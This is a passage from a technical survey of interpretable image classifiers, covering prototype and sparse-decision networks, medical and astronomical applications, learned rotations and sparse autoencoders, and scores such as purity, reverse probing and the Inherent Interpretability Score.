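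On CIFAR-10, images that the gated network misclassified tended to activate channels belonging to similar classes, such as cars and trucks or ships and planes. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that shared channels cause the errors. But cars and trucks both have wheels and windows, and one channel that responds to wheels on both is easier to describe than two channels that each respond to wheels on one. Ranking channels by their mutual information with a single class would put the shared channel below the other two, although a person would probably find it the clearest.

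## Deciding from a small set of sparse features

When every class has its own channels, the number of channels a person must learn grows with the number of classes. Another group of designs keeps this number small by changing the last step of the network so that only a few channels contribute to each class's score. A person can then check a decision by going through those channels.

Papers on these networks usually claim that a decision depends on only a few features and that people can understand those features. Counting the nonzero weights is enough to establish the first claim but gives no evidence for the second, because a score computed from five channels is only as clear as the channels themselves.

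### A scoring sheet for prototypes

Earlier "prototype" networks classify a picture by comparing its patches with typical patches learned in training, and they pull pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes. This can produce polysemantic prototypes, which represent more than one concept. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task where the pictures in one class show a sun or a dog and those in the other show neither. A single prototype that covers both suns and dogs is enough to solve this task.

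PIP-Net therefore starts by training its channels without class labels. A convolutional network, either ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-tiny, divides the picture into a grid of 28 by 28 or 26 by 26 patches. At each patch, softmax turns the channels' activations into shares, as in the USB. A channel's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its highest share anywhere in the picture.

Two losses shape the channels. For the alignment loss, the training program alters each picture in two different ways that a person would still consider similar, then compares the shares z′ and z″ at matching patches:

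L(A) = −average over patches of log(z′ · z″)

The loss is zero only if both versions give the whole share to the same channel. If both give 0.9 to one channel and 0.1 to another, the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If both split the share equally between the same two channels, the loss is 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors concentrating the share in one channel as well as agreement between the versions.

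A network could also bring this loss to zero with one channel that is active everywhere. The second loss prevents this by requiring every channel to appear in each batch of training pictures:

L(T) = −average over channels of log(tanh(sum of the channel's presence scores in the batch))

The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. A channel whose presence scores sum to 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.31, while one whose scores sum to 3 gets a penalty of 0.005. Common things such as sky can therefore appear in many pictures with almost no penalty.

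A channel can have two meanings and still satisfy both losses. If the same channel is the strongest for both suns and dogs, both versions of each picture still activate it, and the channel is in use. The losses make a channel respond consistently when a picture changes slightly, but we can only tell whether it has a single meaning by measuring it.

After this stage, Nauta and colleagues train the whole network together with a layer of non-negative weights that connect channels to classes. To get a class's score, the network multiplies each channel's presence score by that channel's weight for the class and adds the results, as in this made-up example with a photograph of a cardinal.

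| Channel | Presence | Weight for "cardinal" | Contribution | Weight for "blue jay" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Red wing | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue wing | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 4.2 | | 1.8 |

The crest adds to the blue jay score, but another class scores higher because the picture shows no blue wing. If a picture contains nothing relevant, every score stays near zero and the network can return no prediction. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of pet pictures, the network also accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures.

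To push irrelevant weights to zero, each score s is replaced with log(s² + 1) before softmax during training. Scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 would ordinarily give the second class a share of 0.98, so lowering the other two scores would improve the result very little. The new formula reduces that share to 0.85, so training can still gain by removing weights that support the wrong classes.

The table shows the results on CUB's 200 bird species, 196 types of car, and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The last column gives the number of channels that have a presence score above 0.1 and support the predicted class.

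| Pictures | Network | Accuracy | Channels used by any class | Channels behind one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 4 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 5 |
| Cars | ConvNeXt | 88.2% | 515 | 4 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 669 | 4 |
| Pets | ConvNeXt | 92.0% | 172 | 2 |
| Pets | ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 346 | 5 |

A single decision is short, but someone who wants to understand the whole bird classifier has to learn several hundred channels.

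### How pure the prototypes are

Nauta and colleagues tested readability separately with a measure they call purity. For each channel, they take the ten highest-scoring patches, each 32 by 32 pixels, and count how many contain the centre of the same bird part. If eight contain the centre of an eye, the purity is 0.8.

On test images, PIP-Net's average purity was 0.93 with ConvNeXt and 0.65 with ResNet-50. Earlier prototype networks, all built on a ResNet, scored between 0.14 and 0.46. Both versions of PIP-Net used the same losses, so the gap between them suggests that the losses alone do not guarantee that each prototype has a single meaning. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt benefits from the way it cuts the image into patches at the start, and that ResNet-50 does worse because it has 2,048 channels to ConvNeXt's 768.

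Purity can understate how clear a channel is. For example, a channel that responds to anything bright blue is easy to describe but doesn't correspond to a single part. The score can also be too high, because the ten patches used to calculate it reveal little about the channel's weaker responses.

In a second test, Nauta and colleagues included weaker responses by using every patch where a channel's presence score exceeded 0.5. They used PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and outlined parts. On average, 92% of a channel's patches overlapped with the same part. This is better evidence than looking at only the ten strongest patches, although overlapping a part is easier than matching its outline. The network reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

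A channel can also be pure but add little to an explanation. If it responds only to the wing of one species, the explanation amounts to "this is a cardinal because it has a cardinal's wing". The channel still scores as pure, because every patch it responds to shows a wing.

### Five features from a pool of fifty

The SLDD ("sparse low-dimensional decision") model limits both the total number of features and the number used per class. Each feature is one channel of the last convolutional layer, averaged over the image. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) chose an average of five features per class to stay within the limit of about seven items that Rudin also cites.

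They start by training an ordinary network with an additional loss, described below. An algorithm called glm-saga then fits a linear classifier to the network's features, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. They relax the penalty until the classifier uses a new feature, add that feature to the pool, and start again until the pool has 50 features. They use the same algorithm to fit the final weights, about five per class, then freeze those weights and retrain the layers before them.

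On ImageNet, this retraining raised the accuracy of the classifier with 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%. The features must have changed considerably, so a label that someone gave to a channel in the original network may no longer apply.

The additional loss encourages the features behind a decision to respond in different places. A closely related measure, diversity@5, uses the five channels with the largest weights for the predicted class:

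diversity@5 = (1/5) · Σ over locations of max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅)

Here s₁ to s₅ are the channels' activation maps after softmax over locations, so each map sums to 1. The result is 1 if each of the five channels responds at a single, different location, and 1/5 if they all respond at the same one. The loss is a weighted version of this sum over all channels, with little weight on channels that are weak in the picture or unimportant for the class.

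Adding the loss raised diversity@5 on the bird pictures from 46.5% to 72.6% and accuracy from 83.4% to 84.0%. The rise in diversity mainly confirms that training worked, since the loss and the measure are so similar. The loss also discourages some pairs of readable features, such as a channel for red beaks and another for curved beaks, because both would respond at the same place.

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the features with CUB's labels for attributes such as beak shape to find what the features meant. For each feature and attribute, they took the feature's average value in pictures with the attribute, subtracted its average in the others, and divided by the feature's full range. In one network, they found features linked to colours and to needle-shaped beaks. The needle-beak feature had a nonzero weight for all four species with such a beak in more than 30% of their pictures.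 Other features had no clear match, and the authors say that aligning all 50 with human concepts is still difficult.

### From weights to a sum of five

Even with five features per class, a person has to interpret the sizes of the weights. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) limits the relation between a feature and a class to positive, negative or neutral. QPM (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) assigns each class exactly five of the 50 features and scores the class by their unweighted sum.

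QPM chooses the features and the assignments together by solving an optimisation problem. The solver looks for the solution with the highest total of three terms:

- the correlation between each feature and the classes assigned to it
- a penalty for selecting similar features
- a bonus for features that respond in a small area

No two classes can have the same five features. Solving the assignment problem took up to about four hours for birds and cars, and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The rest of the network then adapts to the fixed assignments, as in the SLDD model.

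The table gives the accuracies that Norrenbrock and colleagues report in the QPM paper, all with ResNet-50.

| Network | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Features in the bird network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 731 |
| SLDD | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 |

QPM loses between 0.3 and 1.9 points compared with the ordinary network. It uses far fewer features in total than PIP-Net, but not many fewer per decision. The QPM paper lists 12 features per class for PIP-Net's bird network, but in Nauta and colleagues' table, 12 is the number of channels in a picture that matter for at least one class. Only 5 of those support the predicted class. Since 99.7% of PIP-Net's weights are zero, an average class has about six features.

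The short sums make it easy to compare classes. QPM's representations of the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird differ in one feature, located on the eye. People distinguish the two species by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye, and in the test pictures shown, the network did not predict "Bronzed Cowbird" when no red eye was visible. Its representations of the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ in one, located on the head, and it confused the breeds in pictures where the head was hidden. These are selected examples, but they show that an engineer could use the explanations to predict errors and then test for them.

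A later version, *CHiQPM* (2025), can answer with a set of similar classes instead of one. It uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out pictures to set a cut-off so that the set leaves out the right class at no more than a chosen rate, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for new pictures of the same kind, but it doesn't cover what the model's features mean.

### What a second meaning would change

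QPM discourages channels that merely detect one class mainly by sharing features between classes. With 200 bird species and five features each, a feature is used for 20 species on average, and on ImageNet for 100 classes. A feature shared this widely could represent a general concept such as "pointed ears", or a mixture of unrelated things. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that such polysemantic features are still likely. They use four measures, none of which tests how well individual features match human concepts.

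| Measure on birds | Ordinary ResNet-50 | PIP-Net | SLDD | QPM | Must a second meaning lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial diversity | 57.7% | 99.1% | 88.2% | 90.1% | No |
| Class-independence | 98.0% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% | No, it may raise it |
| Contrastiveness | 74.4% | 99.5% | 87.2% | 96.0% | No |
| Structural grounding | 34.0% | 6.7% | 29.2% | 47.9% | No |

Spatial diversity is a corrected form of diversity@5, which rises when a channel's activations become larger, even if their spatial pattern stays the same. For example, the peak of a map with values 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a softmax share of 0.48, but multiplying the map by ten raises that share to nearly 1. Spatial diversity corrects this by dividing each map by its average before applying the softmax.

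Class-independence is the share of a feature's total activation that lies outside its strongest class. PIP-Net scores 75.6%, so an average channel has about a quarter of its activation on one species out of 200, which supports the criticism that many of PIP-Net's channels are class detectors. But a high score doesn't show that a feature is interpretable, because a channel that responds to many unrelated things also scores high. The ordinary network, whose features these methods are meant to replace, has the highest score.

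Contrastiveness measures how clearly a feature's values separate into "on" and "off". It equals 1 minus the overlap between two bell curves fitted to the values. Like the stability score S, contrastiveness can be perfect for a channel with two meanings.

Structural grounding compares how similar classes are in the network with how similar they are in CUB's attribute labels. For the 25 pairs of species most alike in the labels, it divides their total similarity in the network by their total similarity in the labels. In QPM, two classes that share three of five features have a similarity of 0.6. The cowbirds have a similarity of 0.97 in the labels. If the other pairs are about as close, QPM's score means that the paired species share an average of 2.3 features. Similar birds thus tend to have similar explanations, but this can happen even if nobody can name the features they share.

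Purity and the comparison with attributes are the only measures in these papers that test what a single channel means. PIP-Net's high purity with ConvNeXt is therefore the best evidence that individual channels can be understood. QPM provides better evidence than PIP-Net that a network can base each decision on a few features and keep most of its accuracy.

### Reading galaxies

In astronomy and medicine, the person who reads the features can be an expert in what the pictures show. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, trained networks to estimate physical properties of galaxies from photographs. One was metallicity, defined here as the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas, which astronomers normally measure from a spectrum.

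Wu's Sparse Feature Network is a ResNet-18 with one change. After it averages each of the final convolutional layer's 512 channels over the image, it keeps the four highest values and sets the rest to zero. The estimate is a weighted sum of those four values.

Two features were enough to predict metallicity with an error of 0.087 on the logarithmic dex scale, or a factor of about 1.22. With four features the error was 0.086, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network. When Wu instead trained an ordinary network and then kept only its two main directions of variation, the error was 0.175, so limiting the features during training worked much better than doing so afterwards.

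Wu interpreted the two features by looking at the galaxies that activated them most. One feature responded to red, face-on galaxies with a bright core and raised the metallicity estimate, while the other responded to blue, edge-on discs and lowered it. A galaxy's orientation towards Earth does not affect its chemistry, but it does affect the measurements the network learned from. The survey's instrument collects light through a fibre, which also picks up a disc's metal-poor outskirts when the disc is edge-on. Astronomers had already attributed the link between tilt and low metallicity to this bias, so the feature exposed a known flaw in the training data.

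The descriptions were checked very little. They are one astronomer's reading of the strongest examples, and the "red, face-on" feature was active in 99.6% of galaxies, most of which cannot fit that description. Wu also tried to predict both features from Zoobot, a network trained on volunteers' descriptions of galaxy shapes. Zoobot's features accounted for only 25% of the variation in the "red, face-on" feature and 11% in the "blue, edge-on" one. Wu concludes that the two networks extract different information. The result also casts some doubt on the descriptions, because a feature that mainly recorded whether a disc is edge-on should be easier to predict from information about shape, although colour may explain part of the mismatch.

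### Reading retinas

The sparse BagNet instead limits how many places in the image contribute to a decision. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues built it to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that first appears as tiny lesions on the retina (*Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, 2023).

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1x1 convolutions replace many of the 3x3 ones, so that each location in the last layer depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. Ordinarily the network averages the channels over the picture and then weights them. Djoumessi and colleagues reversed these two steps, which leaves the result unchanged but produces a map of evidence for each class:

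A(c, i, j) = Σ w(d, c) · F(d, i, j)

Here F(d, i, j) is the activation of channel d at row i and column j, and w(d, c) is its weight for class c. The score for each class is the average of its map. To make the maps sparse, the training loss includes the term λ · Σ|A|, which penalizes every nonzero value in them.

The table shows the results for detecting disease severe enough to need a referral. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the network finds.

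| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Highlighted patches with a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 81.0% | – |
| BagNet without the penalty | 93.6% | 77.9% | 22% |
| Sparse BagNet | 92.8% | 75.0% | 79% |

An ophthalmologist had marked the lesions in 15 test pictures for the last column. When Djoumessi and colleagues showed her the highlighted patches where she had marked no lesion, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. This is promising for a screening tool, but she knew the network had picked these patches. Mixing in patches it hadn't highlighted would have made the check more convincing. The test also doesn't measure how many of the marked lesions the map missed.

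When the sparse network had to assign one of five grades, it never recognised severe disease, the fourth grade, and labelled 95% of those cases as moderate. Its overall accuracy was still 85.0%, close to the 86.4% of the BagNet without the penalty, because only 3% of the pictures have that grade. The penalty seems to have removed evidence that the network needed, since the BagNet without it has equally small patches and identified 52% of severe cases. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the lesions in advanced disease are too large for the network's design, but that can't be the whole explanation.

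In *Soft-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2025) applied the same evidence layer and penalty to a standard ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and tested them on retinal photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. With the penalty, accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of that of the original networks. Reversing the two steps without a penalty should not change what the ResNet-50 can compute, yet its accuracy on X-rays fell from 95.3% to 94.2%. Differences of about a point may therefore come from chance in training.

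Clinicians had marked lesions in 65 of the photographs and 40 of the scans. The sparse maps generally located these lesions more precisely than the other methods Djoumessi and Berens compared on the ResNet-50, but an older heat-map method did better for the three strongest patches in the photographs. However, each location in a standard network draws on a much larger area of the image than in a BagNet, so a high value over a lesion may partly depend on something elsewhere in the eye. A clinician can't rule this out by looking at the patch.

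## Finding readable directions in ordinary networks

Semantic bottlenecks and QPM's short sums require retraining at least part of the network. The main alternative is to leave the network unchanged and look for directions (fixed weighted sums of a layer's channels) that are sparse and match concepts better than the channels do. Bau and colleagues' experiments with random rotations did not settle whether such directions exist.

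### Learning a rotation without labels

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas looked for a better rotation. If a layer had perfect detectors for "car", "plane", "sky", "red" and "white", a patch of a red car would activate only "car" and "red", because many concepts exclude each other. The researchers therefore searched for directions of which only a few are active at any location, hoping that these would match concepts. The USB also relies on such directions matching concepts, but it changes the network.

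Each detector *i* has a direction w(i) of length 1. Its output at location *p* is

y(p, i) = σ( (w(i) · x(p) − b) / M )

where x(p) holds the values of all the channels at that location, b is a threshold, and σ is the sigmoid function. M sets how gradually the output rises from 0 to 1. The directions are at right angles and there are as many of them as channels, so together they form a rotation and lose no information. Training minimises four losses, using pictures from Broden without their labels.

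The sparsity loss turns the outputs at a location into shares, q(i) = y(i) / Σ y, and penalises the entropy of the shares. Because it ignores the size of the outputs, the loss can be just as low when every detector responds weakly as when one responds strongly. For example, outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, and so do outputs of 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01, although none of the second set is above 0.5.

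The maximum-activation loss, −Σ q(i) · log₂ y(i), is 0.57 for the first set of outputs and 2.89 for the second, so minimizing it pushes the leading detector towards 1.

One detector that is active everywhere would satisfy both losses. The inactive-classifier loss prevents this by penalising any detector that is active at too few locations:

(1/ν) · max(0, ν − average of y^γ over all locations)

Here γ is 2.5, which gives outputs near 0.5 little weight. In a typical setting with 512 detectors, ν is 0.7/512, so each detector must cover about 0.14% of all locations.

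Finally, the margin loss, 1/M, favours a gradual sigmoid. When M is tiny, even a value just above the threshold gives an output near 1, but when M is larger, most values must lie well away from the threshold for the outputs to be close to 0 or 1.

### Why right angles

The researchers required the directions to be at right angles so that responses to independent concepts would stay independent. If the directions for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, a stronger response to "car" would tend to come with a stronger response to "red". Concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "sky", could have directions more than 90 degrees apart, but the directions in a large set can't all be much more than 90 degrees from one another. With 512 directions, the largest angle that every pair can have is 90.1 degrees. The researchers acknowledge that right angles do not suit concepts that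 belong together, such as a car and its wheels.

They also measured the angles between 660 directions from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a supervised method that trains one linear classifier per concept. The average angle was 85.7 degrees in a ResNet-18 and 88.2 degrees in a VGG-16, which they took as support for concept directions being at right angles. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are usually within five degrees of a right angle. Some pairs of concepts were also much closer, the closest being 45.5 degrees apart.

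### Scores that treat duplicates differently

To compare sets of directions, the researchers adapted both AUiC and the count of unique detectors. They chose each detector's label on one part of Broden and measured its IoU with that label, φ(i), on another. The two scores are

S1 = ∫ Σ 1[φ(i) ≥ ξ] dξ

S2 = ∫ ψ(ξ) dξ

with ξ running from 0 to 1. In S1, the sum counts the detectors whose IoU is at least ξ. In S2, ψ(ξ) is the number of different concepts with at least one such detector.

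As with AUiC, the integrals have simpler equivalents. S1 is the sum of all the detectors' IoUs, and S2 is the sum of the best IoU for each concept. If two detectors match "car" with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and a third matches "tree" with 0.1, S1 is 0.6 and S2 is 0.4.

The learned rotation gave a higher S1 than the original channels in all four networks tested (ResNet-18, VGG-16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet). S2 also rose clearly in ResNet-18 but hardly changed in VGG-16. In VGG-16, the rotation therefore seems to have produced more or better detectors mainly for concepts that the layer already covered. Without the inactive-classifier loss, S1 fell well below that of the original channels.

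Some of the gain in S1 may come from thresholds rather than directions, because the learned detectors used learned thresholds while the original channels used Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% threshold. Searching for each channel's best threshold, as in AUiC, would have made the baseline fairer.

The comparison with the supervised directions covered only objects and parts. On S1, the learned rotation was well ahead, and in VGG-16 even the original channels beat the supervised directions. On S2, the supervised directions were well ahead, especially in ResNet-18. The supervised directions score the same on both measures because each one has its own concept.

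Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas suggest that the supervised method is at a disadvantage because it allows only one direction per concept, while a network may use several. They may be right, but S1 would favour their unsupervised method even if they were wrong. An unsupervised detector gets whichever label fits best, so many detectors can share a few easy concepts, whereas a supervised direction has to detect its assigned concept, however rare or difficult. S2 is the better guide to how much of a scene the directions can describe.

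### One direction to read, another to write

A later method no longer requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue that each concept needs two directions, one for detecting it and one along which the network represents how much of it is present.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels. A wheel adds (1, 0) to them and a shadow adds (1, 1). Reading the layer along (1, 0) gives 1 for both, so this reading can't distinguish them. Reading along (1, −1) gives 1 for the wheel and 0 for the shadow, so it detects wheels well. But adding (1, −1) to the layer would lower the second channel, which a wheel doesn't do. To test how the network would react to more "wheel", one has to add a multiple of (1, 0).

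The method estimates the writing direction from how the channels vary with the detector's output z:

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

The search also uses the network's later layers. An additional loss aligns the cases where the detectors are uncertain with those where the network's prediction is uncertain, which favours concepts that affect the output. On synthetic data, Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered the directions they had built in. On real networks, their directions often matched concepts substantially better than those from two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation.

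### Sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't have more directions than the layer has channels, which is a problem if the layer holds more concepts than channels. A sparse autoencoder removes this limit. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites a layer's values x as a longer list of features z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

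Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty λ · Σ|z| on the features. Each row of W_enc is a reading direction, and the matching column of W_dec is a writing direction. Unlike the sparse coding layers in Dai and colleagues' networks, the autoencoder isn't part of the network it describes.

The penalty also shrinks activations and can reduce weak ones to zero. In the earlier sparse coding example, a pattern that matched the input exactly got an activation of 0.9 instead of 1. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes the common alternative, a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Other failures are harder to avoid. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, features may collapse, duplicate each other or absorb one another. A wheel feature would be partly absorbed if a feature for bus wheels replaced it whenever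 a bus appeared. The wheel feature would then look like a general wheel detector but miss the wheels on buses.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had found polysemantic channels. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had channels. Earlier researchers had found channels that detect curves at different angles, but some angles had no detector. Gorton tested the autoencoder features on artificial curves at many angles and found detectors for several of the missing ones.

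Another channel responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's strongest response shrank and those of the other two grew. The number of meanings a feature appears to have can thus depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

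Gorton inspected images from ten levels of a feature's activation, not only the strongest, which makes it easier to notice when the feature also responds to a second kind of image. But these results are examples, and the paper does not show systematically that they are typical. Many features in one layer also drew on several of its parallel branches, so an autoencoder trained on a single branch would capture only part of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer would also capture only in part.

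### Landing gear and engines

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, June 2026) gives a less optimistic view of late layers. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt-tiny to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last stage, which has 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid.

Sharma ranked the features by strength, inspected the top 100, and chose eight that seemed clear and varied. Even among these, one responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and another to the fairings under a wing but also to parts of the fuselage. For three of the eight, all 50 of the strongest patches came from a single family of aircraft, so those features may partly represent the class itself.

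The autoencoder's reconstruction explained 99.78% of the variance in the original values, but this doesn't show that the features are a good description. With 1,536 features, an autoencoder could copy all 768 channels exactly by using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. Those features would be no easier to read than the channels. A reconstruction score is informative only alongside the number of features active at a typical location, which Sharma does not report.

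Sharma then tested whether the classifier relies on the eight features, using the 50 patches that activated each feature most. One test blurred the picture around the patch, and the other set the feature to zero at every location. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Change | Fall in the score of the right class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the area around the patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
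| Blurring a random area of the same picture | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Setting the feature to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Setting a random feature to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring an area weakens every feature that responds there, while the other test removes one feature completely. Blurring has about 46 times the effect, so nearly all of its effect must come through other features. The features point to places that matter, but the classifier hardly depends on any single one. Sharma notes that removing one feature at a time may understate the importance of a concept that several features share.

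Researchers usually explain such features by the pictures that activate them most strongly, as Sharma did. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail for features that don't respond to one particular place in a picture. *Beyond the Hard Budget* measures interpretability by the Monosemanticity Score, which is high when a feature's most activating pictures resemble each other. A feature with a second, weaker meaning could therefore still get a high score.

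### Predicting clusters from concepts

Other researchers score a whole layer at once without examining any channel or direction. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, asked how well named concepts predict which pictures a network treats as similar. They computed a vector for each picture and sorted the vectors into K = 1,000 clusters with K-means, which groups vectors that lie close together. A linear model then tried to predict each picture's cluster from its list of concepts. The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

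I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

Suppose a network forms four equally large clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The entropy of the clusters is 2 bits. If the labels give both colour and shape, no uncertainty remains about a picture's cluster, and the score is 2 bits. If they give only shape, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the score is 1 bit. In practice, the linear model's error on held-out pictures is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so the measured score is a lower limit on the true score. Laina and colleagues normalise the score to make networks easier to compare.

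Predicting clusters from concepts can reveal combinations that the usual test misses. For example, if two red clusters lie at opposite corners of a square and two blue clusters lie at the other corners, no straight line separates red from blue. A linear classifier for colour would then do no better than chance, even though each cluster is easy to describe.

Laina and colleagues labelled ImageNet pictures with other models' predictions of objects, scenes, materials, textures and styles, and added ImageNet's own classes. They compared networks trained with and without human labels. MoCo, SwAV, OBoW and DINO are methods of training without labels. Linear accuracy in the table is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on a network's unchanged output vectors.

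| Network | Training | Linear accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1 | 60.6% | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | 73.8% | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Human labels | – | 83.2 |
| ViT-Base | MoCo-v3 | 76.7% | 79.1 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 78.2% | 81.5 |
| ViT-Base | Human labels | – | 94.4 |

The score correlates strongly with linear accuracy, though the rankings differ. Among the table's ResNets trained without labels, SwAV is the most accurate but scores below OBoW and MoCo-v3. Part of the correlation probably arises because the list of concepts includes the ImageNet classes used to measure accuracy. For MoCo-v3 on a ResNet-50, those classes alone gave a score of 67.7, and no other group of concepts added more than 1.5. The high scores of the networks trained with labels may mainly show that they group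 pictures by the classes they learned.

### The Inherent Interpretability Score

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, measure how much accuracy survives when a classifier sees only concept scores. They represent each concept by a vector c(i) and score a picture on it with the product c(i) · x. They set a fraction s of the scores to zero, starting with the smallest, and train a linear classifier on the rest. The accuracy retention rate and the Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) are

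ARR(s) = accuracy from the remaining concept scores / accuracy from x itself

IIS = ∫ ARR(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

If a network has an accuracy of 80%, and the classifier reaches 76% with half the concept scores, ARR(0.5) is 0.95.

Shen and colleagues used four sets of concepts. Three consisted of image patches, which were used singly in the first set, grouped by similarity in the second and grouped during training in the third. The fourth consisted of phrases that the language model GPT-3 produced for each class, with 4,751 in total for ImageNet. They tested 14 networks, of which nine were convolutional (five ResNets and four ConvNeXts) and five were transformers.

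More accurate networks generally had a higher IIS on ImageNet with every set of concepts. With the phrases as concepts, the same held for CUB and two datasets of small images. The pattern was more regular within a family of networks, such as ResNets of different depths, than between families. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for some of the transformers.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Retained |
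|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 80.6% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 78.7% | 96.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.6% | 81.9% | 97.9% |
| ViT-Large | 88.0% | 86.9% | 98.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy do not conflict in networks trained for accuracy. Their result shows that stronger networks lose a smaller share of their accuracy when a classifier has to work from these concept scores, but it is much less certain that people could read those scores.

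Most of the area under the curve covers lists of concepts too long for anyone to read. With 4,751 concepts, someone who can consider seven at once could follow the classifier only when s is above 0.998, a range that contributes less than 0.002 to the IIS. When s is close to 0, thousands of concept scores can preserve all the information in a few hundred or a few thousand channels, whatever the concepts are. Random directions could do this too, much as bottlenecks trained on irrelevant concepts worked for Losch and colleagues. Comparing the IIS of the named concepts with that of random directions would show how much the named concepts contribute.

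The IIS is also a ratio, so a network with low accuracy can score well because it has little accuracy to lose. Shen and colleagues observed this early in training, when accuracy was low with or without the concepts. They consider this effect irrelevant for fully trained networks.

They also fine-tuned networks to do well on a simplified form of the score, and a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.4%. This doesn't show that readability improves accuracy, because the simplified form replaces the named concepts with directions learned during training. In a separate series of tests, accuracy was 76.6% without sparsity and 77.1% at the best setting, so sparsity accounts for only about a third of the gain there.

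The IIS and reverse probing measure whether a layer contains information about concepts. They don't measure inspectability in the sense of AUiC, which depends on whether someone can find that information by looking at single channels. Rotating a layer doesn't change the distances between its vectors, so K-means finds the same clusters. Concept vectors rotate along with the layer, so the products c(i) · x stay the same too. A random rotation like the one that removed 80% of AlexNet's unique detectors would therefore leave both scores unchanged.

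### Search or redesign

The strongest argument for searching an ordinary network for readable directions is that the network keeps its full accuracy, while QPM and the USBs lose some. Searching also works when nobody can retrain the network. However, every new layer needs its own search, and Gorton trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activation vectors.

Reconstruction error matters for autoencoders but not for rotations. The network can still use information that an autoencoder fails to rebuild, but no feature represents it, and even a small error can matter if the classifier relies on the missing information. Because a rotation leaves nothing out, one can rewrite the next layer's weights to take the rotated values as input, then calculate exactly how much each direction adds to each of that layer's sums.

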